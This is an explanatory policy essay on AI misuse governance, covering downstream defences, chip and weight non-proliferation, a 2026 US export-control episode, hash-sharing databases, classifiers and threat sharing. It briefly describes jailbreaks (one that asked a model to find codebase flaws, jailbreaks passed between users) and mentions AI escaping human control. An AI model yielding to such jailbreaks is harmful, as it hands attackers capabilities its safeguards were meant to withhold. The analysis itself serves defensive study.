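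The most popular item also combined two practices, incident reporting and the exchange of threat intelligence, so we can't tell from its score which of them the experts valued. The other two favourites are forms of prevention carried out before release, and Mengesha thinks prevention already gets most of the attention. The survey therefore supports borrowing from hazardous industries in general more than it supports his priority.

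### Known hazards and countable failures

Critics can object that the older fields regulate hazards they understand. An aviation authority knows what a crash is and can calculate the rate of crashes per flight. Mengesha concedes that AI harms have blurred edges, which makes them hard to fit into the standard categories that other fields use. Trout acknowledges that AI has not yet had an accident like Three Mile Island, so there is no direct evidence of how the industry would react to one.

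People can prepare for an event without agreeing on how likely it is. Mengesha recommends robust decision making, in which analysts test a plan against hundreds of possible futures and look for those in which it fails. Two companies might disagree completely about whether a model could escape human control and still tell each other whom they would call if it did. The nuclear operators created their institute after one accident, without waiting for more.

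This answer works well for response plans, but less well for practices that require a numerical estimate of risk. Hatz describes proposals to copy a nuclear industry rule by requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a set level. Without a record of failures, a developer and its regulator may have no good way to settle whether the risks are below that level.

### Sharing, trigger and learning

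Information sharing may be the slowest of the transfer conditions to establish. According to the Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023), fear of antitrust liability and distrust among companies and government helped delay American legislation on cybersecurity information sharing until 2015. AI companies also worry that warning others about a dangerous capability would reveal to rivals what their models can do.

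An if-then plan also needs a trigger that someone can observe. The start of the Medicare emergency could be defined as the intrusion in June, OpenAI's discovery of it, or the Australian confirmation in September. A plan triggered by the intrusion could not have been activated at the time, because nobody had noticed it. Some experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues had a similar reservation about safety drills, which they thought would help with sudden emergencies but much less with bias or slow damage to democracy.

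Nuclear operators could learn from the accident at Three Mile Island and change how they ran their plants. When a harm is too severe to learn from after it happens, tabletop exercises can partly replace real accidents as a source of lessons, though staff can only rehearse failures that someone has thought of.

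## The case for controlling AI misuse elsewhere

Most of the proposals described so far rely heavily on AI companies to prevent misuse. Some researchers think the main defences should be elsewhere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would strengthen the organisations that attackers target or depend on, such as hospitals, email services and laboratory suppliers. Advocates of non-proliferation would instead limit who can obtain advanced chips, model weights or permission to train the most powerful models, much as governments limit access to enriched uranium.

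### What a model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, start with phishing emails, which trick people into opening harmful files or giving away passwords. Such an email might remind an employee of a deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The harmful content is in the attachment, which the attacker never has to show to the model that writes the email. To ensure that a model never writes a phishing email, a provider would have to stop it from writing any emails, including ordinary marketing emails.

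Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology and propaganda. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that never helped him would have to refuse bioengineers too. A propagandist doesn't need false statements. They cite research on social media that found true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did. An attacker could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself.

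They reason from these cases that the harm in an answer depends on how someone uses it, and that a model usually lacks this information, which an attacker can withhold. Any rule applied inside the model will therefore refuse harmless requests, miss harmful ones, or both. So the main defences have to be where the attacker uses the answer.

Giving the model more context creates other dangers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model with access to a user's personal data might judge intentions better. But such access would break the basic computer security rule of giving each system only the access it needs, and attackers might steal the data through the model.

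Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use for safeguards in models. Refusals deter casual attackers, and models should refuse to produce child-abuse imagery because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also think it is much easier to investigate an account after it has made hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They therefore object much more to relying on refusals than to investigations by trust-and-safety teams.

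A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and objects to ruling out either in advance. The phishing example is also less convincing for AI agents. It assumes that the attacker's own software combines the steps (searching social media, choosing targets, writing emails, using stolen passwords) and that the model receives them one at a time. An attacker who gives the whole job to one agent reveals most of the plan to the provider. Splitting up the work avoids this but takes effort and skill, so the provider may still stop less capable attackers.

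### Defences where attacks land

Narayanan and Kapoor would counter phishing by improving email filters, browser warnings about malicious websites, operating-system security and staff training. Defenders developed these measures over decades against human attackers, and the measures work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on checks when people buy materials, equipment or synthetic DNA.

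Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) generalize this idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describing a chain of five events: someone develops an AI capability, other people gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most AI governance tries to change the first two. Adaptation takes those as given and tries to reduce the other three, as in their example of a criminal who uses a model to steal a company's secrets.

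| Type of adaptation | What it reduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Make the names and contact details of staff harder to find |
| Defence | The first harm | Train staff to recognise fake emails and let very few people open sensitive files |
| Remedy | The wider damage | Keep some false documents on the servers, so that stolen files are less useful |

Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to AI with preparing for climate change, which receives an estimated 27% of climate finance. They want adaptation to accompany controls on models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which covers open-weight models, likewise says that preparation must reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them.

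Narayanan and Kapoor go further and think most attempts to restrict access make society less resilient. If only a few companies have powerful models, many products will depend on the same model and share its weaknesses, just as the computers that worms spread through in the 2000s shared the weaknesses of Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers can study the models closely, and defenders lose tools that determined attackers may build for themselves.

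*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same authors, draws on the history of software testing. For years, freely available programs have found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made these programs a core part of their defences. The essay acknowledges that the internet's early years were still rough, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

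### Slow and poor defenders

Browser makers have expert security staff and can update millions of computers, but many other potential victims are much less prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. The volunteer who maintains the image library might publish a fix the same day, but a hospital with the old version inside a scanner may have to wait for the manufacturer to update it. The action condition fails if the hospital is warned but can't act.

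Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, because anyone can now fabricate a realistic video, everybody has to learn new ways of deciding what to believe. They think that developers, who profit from the beneficial uses, have a moral responsibility to bear some of this cost, but that no existing law can make them.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose public investment in testing for organisations that cannot afford it, rewards for people who report vulnerabilities in systems outside the technology industry, and early warnings. They explain that governments have done little of this because resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict one company with a single order. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that governments have a more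 selfish reason to act, because a country's gains from AI depend on how much remains after losses from accidents and misuse. But Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation also counts against their own plan, at least in the short term, because the plan depends on governments becoming better at something they have long done badly.

Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most measures work. Email filtering is an unusually favourable example because its failures are frequent and survivable, so defenders can study them. Defences against an engineered pandemic do not meet this learning condition.

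Narayanan and Kapoor reply that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because restrictions on dangerous materials work wherever the attacker got his information. That is true of each attempt, but AI could increase the number of attempts. Suppose supplier checks stop nine out of ten dangerous buyers. If AI advice encourages a hundred people to try instead of ten, ten will get through instead of one.

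### Chips, weights and the right to train

Some researchers prefer non-proliferation mainly because one attack could kill thousands or millions of people. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes one version of this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She says Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into models to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely.

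Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a wider system of control. Governments would first require companies to report very large training runs and assess their risks, and might later require official approval. The usual threshold is 10^26 computing operations. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that countries enforced adequate rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that passed these checks could import the most advanced chips.

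This scheme would control chips in the way that nuclear controls restrict uranium, because a dangerous developer would need them. Belfield argues that chips are in one respect easier to control. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The largest training runs also need huge data centres that use enough electricity to be noticed.

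Inspectors might be able to detect undeclared training runs without seeing what a company is computing. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. This matters because companies guard their secrets closely. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information.

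Even good inspections cannot keep an agreement in force on their own. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. The IAEA confirmed that Iran continued to comply at first, but Iran gradually stopped honouring its commitments as the sanctions intensified. A chip agreement would face the same danger if a leading power decided that it no longer benefited from the agreement.

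Chips are dual-use, since the same processors can train a model for cancer research or for cyberattacks. Belfield would therefore restrict only very large concentrations of them, which leaves ordinary users alone but also misses anyone who can do harm with fewer chips. Model weights are hard to control because a thief can copy them without removing the original, and no inspector can retrieve every copy. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

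The United States has tried to restrict software before. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, it placed export controls on encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

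### The falling price of a capability

Toner agrees that AI could soon help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks and that society is not ready. She objects to non-proliferation because matching what an older model could do keeps getting cheaper, even as training the best model gets more expensive. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

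Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Governments could begin by watching enrichment plants, but because soil contains traces of uranium, they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She expects AI controls to become more invasive and less effective in the same way.

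She instead proposes using the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments could help infrastructure operators prepare for attacks, build defensive software with the newest models, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that more time before release could help defenders, but they think restrictions can gain a few months at most because open-weight models follow so closely.

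The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. Some are at least as worried about AI escaping human control as about terrorists, and she says her argument doesn't apply to that danger. Chip controls seem more promising to her as a way to limit who can train the largest models, or to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms made huge computing clusters less important.

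Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive at once.

### The June 2026 export controls

The American government tried a blunter form of control on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered even foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The two were the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*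 (2026), but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and a more limited release.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI czar David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help make a cyberweapon work. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness".

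Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much more ordinary jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, this revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If so, the government had run into the image library problem, in which the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work (Cyber Security News, 2026).

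The order also stretched export law. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code or the technology behind it, did not count as an export. Commerce now treated remote access to a model as an export. According to the Harvard Law Review's blog, it cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights alone would have fitted the law better. Ordinary users would not have noticed such a control, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, but the company might have lost access to foreign researchers it needed to fix the model.

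On 26 June, Commerce exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, the same day the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce kept the power to reimpose the controls.

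Supporters of non-proliferation can point out that the government removed a model from worldwide use within hours, which no email filter could do. But the controls lasted less than three weeks and applied to one company, while others continued to offer models that Anthropic considered comparable for the task in question. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether restrictions can keep a capability away from attackers. The government also lifted the controls in exchange for detection and reporting by the provider, which are company-level practices.

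Before the order, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restrictions need a stronger justification when they address harms that have not yet happened, burden people other than the wrongdoers, or bypass normal procedures. The June controls did all three. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the government for applying them to one disfavoured company without publishing any criteria. These objections are to how the government used its power, and a licensing law with clear standards could meet some of them. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

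### What would settle the dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger if powerful models spread widely and well-defended organisations suffered no more damage than before. It would be stronger still if hospitals and schools that received help also avoided an increase in damage. A rise in successful attacks on organisations that had adopted the recommended defences would weaken the case. Researchers would need better data to tell, because little is known about how attackers use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports.

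The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests a way to judge a society's preparedness before an attack. Researchers would choose a particular shock, work out which capacities help a society withstand it, and measure them. For a cyberattack on hospitals, they might measure how long each hospital takes to install an urgent update and how long it can treat patients without its computers.

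The case for non-proliferation depends on how long restrictions delay the spread of a capability. It would be stronger if dangerous capabilities continued to require enormous data centres and thieves failed to obtain the model weights, and weaker each time a freely available model matched a restricted one within a few months. The delay also has to be long enough for defenders to prepare. Six months would be plenty for a browser maker that can update its users in a week, but far too short for a hospital that needs three years to replace its equipment.

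## Shared databases of known harmful material

Child-abuse imagery, which Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse, was the first material that rival platforms worked together to remove. The platforms used shared lists of hashes, and later built a similar list for terrorist material.

Shared databases of harmful material depend on the same items recurring. Abuse photographs and attack videos recur because people keep copying them for years, but an AI model can produce an image or a page of advice that has never existed before.

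### From a file to a match

Suppose a platform finds a still from a livestreamed attack. It computes a hash of the picture and adds the hash to a shared database. When someone uploads a picture to another platform that uses the database, that platform hashes the upload and compares the result with the stored hashes. If two hashes are close enough, the platform removes the picture automatically or asks a person to review it.

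An ordinary hash would catch only exact copies, because changing one pixel changes the whole string. Engineers design perceptual hashes so that a small change to the picture changes the hash only slightly. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to a four-by-four grid of grey squares and calculates their average brightness. It writes 1 for each square lighter than average and 0 for each of the others, which gives 16 binary digits, or bits.

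Now someone adds a white caption to the still and uploads it elsewhere. The caption lightens one dark square enough to change its 0 to a 1. It also raises the average brightness, so a square that was barely lighter than average falls below it and changes from 1 to 0. The copy's hash now differs from the listed one in two bits. A site that accepts up to three differing bits as a match catches the copy.

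| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed still | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | | |
| Copy with a caption | 1010 0010 1110 0101 | 2 | Match |
| Unrelated new picture | 0001 0111 0101 0011 | 8 | No match |

An unrelated picture has a roughly even chance of matching the still on each bit, so on average it differs in 8 of the 16.

A threshold of three bits would be far too loose for a real system with hashes this short. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit hashes, 697 lie within three bits of any given one, so about 1% of unrelated pictures would match a given entry by accident. In a database of 400,000 entries, almost every innocent upload would match at least one. Allowing five differing bits would catch copies that had been edited more heavily, but would raise the rate of accidental matches for each entry to more than 10%.

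Real systems use much longer hashes. Meta's PDQ has 256 bits, so a site can recognize a picture after many small edits and still get few accidental matches. Some accidental matches remain, partly because many innocent pictures share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground. A company that skips human review won't catch these mistakes before acting on them.

A longer hash still describes only an image's pattern of light and dark, not what the image shows, so two photographs of the same crime taken from opposite sides of a room will usually produce unrelated hashes.

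### What the lists contain

The computer scientist Hany Farid and Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, the best-known tool for hashing images, in 2009. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) recounts that Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Nonprofits such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain keep the lists of hashes of child-abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 new images and videos to its list in 2025. Companies supply entries too. According to its *Transparency Report*, Google has contributed hashes of newly found material to NCMEC's database.

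Adoption is wide but incomplete. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of 60 companies that work on child safety, surveyed its members for its *Annual transparency report 2025*. Of the 57 that answered, 37 used PhotoDNA, and 13 had no way to hash videos, down from 17 a year earlier.

Video has been harder partly because companies use different hash formats. A company that uses one format cannot search a list written in another. Nobody can convert the entries, because a hash keeps too little of the original video, so someone who holds the video has to hash it again. The Tech Coalition set up a project with NCMEC, Meta, Google and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn to make NCMEC's list usable in several formats. The project hashed 435,000 videos in 2025, which brought its total to more than 784,000. That total measures how many known videos companies can now look for, not how often they find one.

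GIFCT's terrorism database is smaller, with 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts at the end of 2024, according to its *Our Impact in 2024* (2025). Technology companies had hesitated to build it. Douek describes executives' worry in 2016 that "terrorist speech" had no agreed definition and that governments would press companies to list material from the governments' opponents. After the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened to pass laws if the companies did nothing, and the companies had announced the database by the end of 2016.

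Possessing a child-abuse photograph is a crime almost everywhere, so a correct match in a shared database usually settles what a company should do. A match for a terrorist's manifesto is less conclusive, because the copy may come from a recruiter, a journalist or a historian, and the hash is the same in each case.

### Lantern

Hash lists do not help a company that never receives the file. An offender may approach a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging service and take payment through a third company. The Tech Coalition launched a programme called Lantern in 2023 so that companies could share information about the people and accounts involved, as well as the files.

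A company that finds child exploitation on its own service first acts against it, and may then upload a signal to Lantern, such as an account name, web address, hash or keyword. Other members check the signal against activity on their own services and decide for themselves whether someone has broken their rules. Lantern does not remove anything automatically.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* gives an example. After a request from police, Meta investigated a man who was sharing abuse material and seemed to be arranging meetings with children in exchange for money. Meta reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. It closed the accounts and reported them. Without Meta's information, Block would have found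 it difficult to connect the payments with child abuse.

Cases like this are a small part of what members share through Lantern. Of the 983,602 signals they shared in 2025, 574,702 were web addresses, 369,230 were hashes and only 6,941 were account details. But account details made up 2,283 of the 2,375 signals about grooming and 1,173 of the 1,215 about sextortion, in which someone uses sexual images to blackmail a victim. In both crimes, there may be no known file to match.

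Lantern's results are harder to interpret. In 2025, 23 companies met its standard for active participation, up from 12 a year before. Yet signals led to action against only 31,504 accounts, compared with 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Members report outcomes voluntarily and have changed how they count them, so the drop may be partly due to differences in reporting and counting. The Tech Coalition also acknowledges that members are sharing fewer account details than before and that some signals concern old activity that the recipient has already dealt with. Signals about people probably become outdated faster than hashes do, because an offender can open a new account in minutes, while an old photograph keeps roughly the same hash each time someone reposts it.

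### Where AI material recurs

An AI company that lets users upload pictures faces the same problem as a social media platform, because someone might upload a known abuse photograph and ask a model to alter it. Before the model processes the upload, the company can hash it and check the hash against lists of known material. The lists that work for Facebook will work here too.

Developers can also hash the pictures they collect for training and discard any that match. This keeps known abuse images out of the training data, but it misses images nobody has listed. The finished model may also still be able to produce new ones.

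Once a reviewer has confirmed that an AI-generated image is abusive and added its hash to a list, other companies can recognise copies without needing to know that a model made the original. Saltman and Gilmour (2025), two GIFCT staff members, argue in their policy brief *Artificial Intelligence* that many established methods still work for companies that host AI-generated material, but that companies whose models produce it need new ones.

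People also use AI to disguise files that are already on the lists. Saltman and Gilmour describe footage of attacks such as Christchurch, altered so that cartoon characters cover the victims. Small edits, like the caption on the still, leave a file's perceptual hash close to the original's, but an overlay that covers much of the frame may change the hash too much to fall within the matching threshold. Reviewers can list the altered version when they find it, but someone can then make another with a different overlay.

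Sometimes the same tool produces many different pieces of harmful material, and companies can share information about the tool. Lantern members shared 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All of them were web addresses, and the most common kind led to services that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Each fake is new, so it won't be on a hash list, but thousands may come from the same site, and blocking the site's address or advertisements can prevent them from being made. All the signals came from social-media companies. The Tech Coalition wanted more from AI companies in 2026, and OpenAI has since joined.

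### Where it does not

A newly generated picture, like the unrelated picture in the worked example, will not match a list of known material. Two abusive images that a model makes from the same request may show much the same thing, yet their hashes may differ in about half their bits because the light and dark areas fall in different places. Neither image will match until somebody finds it and adds it to the list, and by then the user may have made a hundred more.

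Chatbot text is even harder to match, because the wording can change with each answer. GIFCT's database does include texts, and a manifesto reposted word for word is as easy to match as a photograph. But two people who ask a chatbot how to carry out the same dangerous laboratory procedure might get answers that share hardly a sentence. An exact hash changes if even a comma moves. Software that looks for shared runs of words can catch a lightly edited copy, but not the same instructions in different words. To recognise those, a company needs a system that can judge what the text means.

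Some text does recur, such as a jailbreak that users copy from one another or a dangerous DNA sequence in a customer's order. Lantern members also shared 32,729 keywords and AI prompts in 2025. These may help companies find people who search for abuse material using the same coded terms, but they would not help much in finding people who describe what they want in their own words.

A hash list also depends on someone finding the first copy, which is unlikely when only the person who asked for a chatbot's answer reads it. The provider can search its own records, but no other company will see the answer unless the user posts it. If the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nothing is uploaded for anyone to check.

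Even if models gave identical answers every time, matching them against a shared list would not work for most dual-use help. In the image library case, a list that recognised the model's answer would flag the maintainer as well as the attacker, and since more people probably fix software than attack it, most matches would be innocent. Hash matching works for child-abuse imagery because the file itself is harmful.

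### Recognising new images

To find images that nobody has listed, companies use classifiers, which are models trained to estimate whether a file belongs to a category. The Tech Coalition found that 41 of its members used classifiers for images in 2025, up from 13 in 2022, and 32 used them for video, up from 4.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child-abuse images that vetted organisations can use for free. The release was part of the package announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier, and OpenAI described it as the first widely available tool with a specific signal for whether an abusive image may be AI-generated.

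OpenAI tested the classifier against its existing tool on pictures that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 100 of them were abusive, the new one would flag about 520 and still find roughly 100. The abusive share would rise from 10% to about 19%, and reviewers would have about 480 fewer innocent pictures to check. Fewer users would have family photographs flagged by mistake. But the comparison does not measure how many abusive pictures both tools miss.

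Outside companies tried it too, and their results are not directly comparable:

- Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were abuse material not seen before.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

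The result from fal matters most for recurrence, because a hash list would have missed all of that material. It also shows why a classifier needs more human review than a hash list does. The other 28% could include known material as well as false positives, but even if only half were false positives, a company that banned users automatically would ban many innocent people. Hash matches need less review because a close match to a long hash is strong evidence that two files are copies, whereas a classifier's score is an estimate about a picture that no reviewer has seen.

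OpenAI also began to interrupt ChatGPT users who try to find abuse material. ChatGPT warns them and suggests sources of help, and OpenAI deletes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. Google Search already shows similar warnings, based partly on research at the University of Kent, and the Tech Coalition says these warnings have measurably reduced harmful searches. Warnings may suit chatbots better than hashing does, because they require only a recognisable attempt to find abuse material, not the reappearance of a known file.

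In their foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), attorneys general likewise call for using several defences at once, because the threat keeps changing and "static solutions are insufficient".

### OpenAI's reports to NCMEC

OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. This increase alone does not show that AI caused a surge in abuse.

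The figures can't show that. A company reports what it detects, so the number rises when it gains users, lets them upload pictures in more places, installs better detection or hires more reviewers. If OpenAI had found one abusive upload in fifty in 2024 and one in two in 2025, its reports would have risen 25-fold with no change in users' behaviour. A report also doesn't necessarily mean that a model made anything, since it may concern a decades-old photograph that a user uploaded or a request that the model refused. One person can set off many reports, so the total is not a count of offenders or victims.

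The figures would be far more useful if they separated these cases. A Tech Coalition working group that included leading AI companies has written a template for reports to NCMEC about AI-generated material, with fields for the prompt, the output and any sign that someone shared the result. Members that build models wrote another for images produced while testing a model's safeguards, where there is usually no suspect or victim. If OpenAI published separate totals for uploads, requests and generated images, along with the number of users and the share that matched existing hash lists, outsiders could begin to tell whether a rise in reports reflects more abuse or better detection. The share that matched would also directly measure how often known material recurs.

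The rise does show that OpenAI now supplies far more reports, which somebody has to sort. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* counts more than 4.7 million suspected records that the network's child-abuse hotlines identified and exchanged that year. Large numbers of poor reports could delay the ones that would help a child, so the precision of a tool like OpenAI's classifier matters to investigators as well as to users.

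### Content cartels

Shared lists spread mistakes as efficiently as good judgements. If one platform wrongly labels a picture as terrorist material and shares the hash, the others are likely to remove it too, and the person who posted it may never learn where the decision came from. Douek, a legal scholar, calls these lists "content cartels", her term for arrangements between platforms to remove material or users together without adequate oversight.

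Shared blocklists can disrupt legitimate use even when they cover child-abuse imagery, where people largely agree on what belongs on the list. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation listed the cover of the Scorpions album *Virgin Killer*. British internet providers blocked a Wikipedia article showing the cover, and most people in the country temporarily could not edit any page on the site.

Errors are more likely with terrorist material. Douek describes how YouTube deleted more than 100,000 videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of human-rights abuses. She fears that a shared database would repeat such mistakes on every platform that uses it. When she wrote in 2020, nobody outside GIFCT's membership knew what its database contained or who had added each item, and no independent body could audit it. After the Christchurch attack, members announced that they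 had added more than 800 hashes, but outsiders could not check whether these included news reports that used clips of the footage. She also objects to measuring success by the number of hashes, since this rewards companies for adding entries whether or not they are accurate. The total of 408,000 has the same weakness as a measure of success.

Small companies are the least able to correct mistakes in a shared database. GIFCT does not require members to delete content that matches an entry, but a site with a handful of staff cannot review every match, so in practice it accepts the judgement of whichever large company added the entry.

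Douek still supports cooperation between platforms. One of her examples is JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that a young Polish man ran alone and that Islamic State supporters had adopted. He couldn't read Arabic well enough to moderate Arabic posts, and one option was to remove them all. Joining GIFCT let him target the propaganda more narrowly. Douek thinks shared tools make sense when material is illegal and fairly easy to define, and when most companies could not build the tools themselves. Even then, she would require independent audits and let a user who wins an appeal on one platform have the shared entry corrected, so that he does not have to appeal to every other platform.

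GIFCT has answered part of this. For its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, a working group examined the criteria for adding material, and START, an American terrorism-research consortium, helped write recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT committed to carrying out during 2025. GIFCT has also widened its board beyond the four founding companies, as a human-rights assessment had recommended. Discord and Twitch won seats for 2026, according to GIFCT's year-end review, *2025* (2025). These changes improve how GIFCT makes its rules, but they do less for someone whose video is already on the list, because they do not by themselves let an outsider inspect an entry or get it removed.

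Lantern's designers had the benefit of this debate and commissioned BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, to assess the programme before it began. Members label every signal, take annual training and must investigate before they act. They removed 44,210 signals in 2025, some because the permitted storage time had run out. They also promise to accept no direct contributions from governments and to disclose any official attempt to gain access within 14 days. Meta's Cash App case shows a gap in this last promise. Police can ask one company to investigate, and that company can then share what it finds with the other members. This was a good outcome in a case of child abuse, but a government could use the same route to pursue a dissident if members extended the programme to political material.

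BSR also warned that companies need dedicated staff to use Lantern properly, which raises again Douek's worry about small companies. A member can delete only the signals it uploaded. If Discord discovers that one of Meta's signals is wrong, it can say so, but the signal stays until Meta removes it.

The danger grows when AI companies move from sharing hashes to sharing classifiers or lists of suspicious users. A wrong hash affects copies of one picture, while a biased classifier repeats the same kind of mistake on future pictures at every company that uses it. Douek saw an early form of this problem in Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for "toxicity". Researchers criticised it for treating already marginalised groups worse. A shared list of suspected attackers could do more harm to an individual. If one provider mistook the maintainer of the image library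 for a criminal and passed on her account details, she might lose access to several models at once, and each company could tell her the accusation came from elsewhere.

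## Sharing threats and flaws between rival developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' models too, and a criminal whose account OpenAI closes can open one with Google the same day. In both cases, one company knows something that would help another prevent harm. Platforms have shared hashes (digital fingerprints) of known child-abuse images, partly because a hash reveals little about the company that supplies it. A report of a flaw in an AI model reveals more, because it shows competitors, regulators and journalists where the model's safeguards are weak.

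Security specialists consider this kind of sharing important. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked it second among the field's priorities in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors sell AI security services, but they don't list sharing among the recommendations likely to benefit their employers.

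### Warnings and fixes

An ISAC collects reports from its members, checks them and distributes the useful ones. Suppose a hospital is emailed an attachment that would lock its files until it paid a ransom. It sends the attachment and the sender's address to the health sector's ISAC. Analysts confirm that the file is malicious, remove anything that identifies the hospital and compare the case with other members' reports. They then send out a warning explaining what to block first, so a second hospital can block the email before it arrives. The first hospital gains nothing from this warning, but it expects to benefit from other members' warnings.

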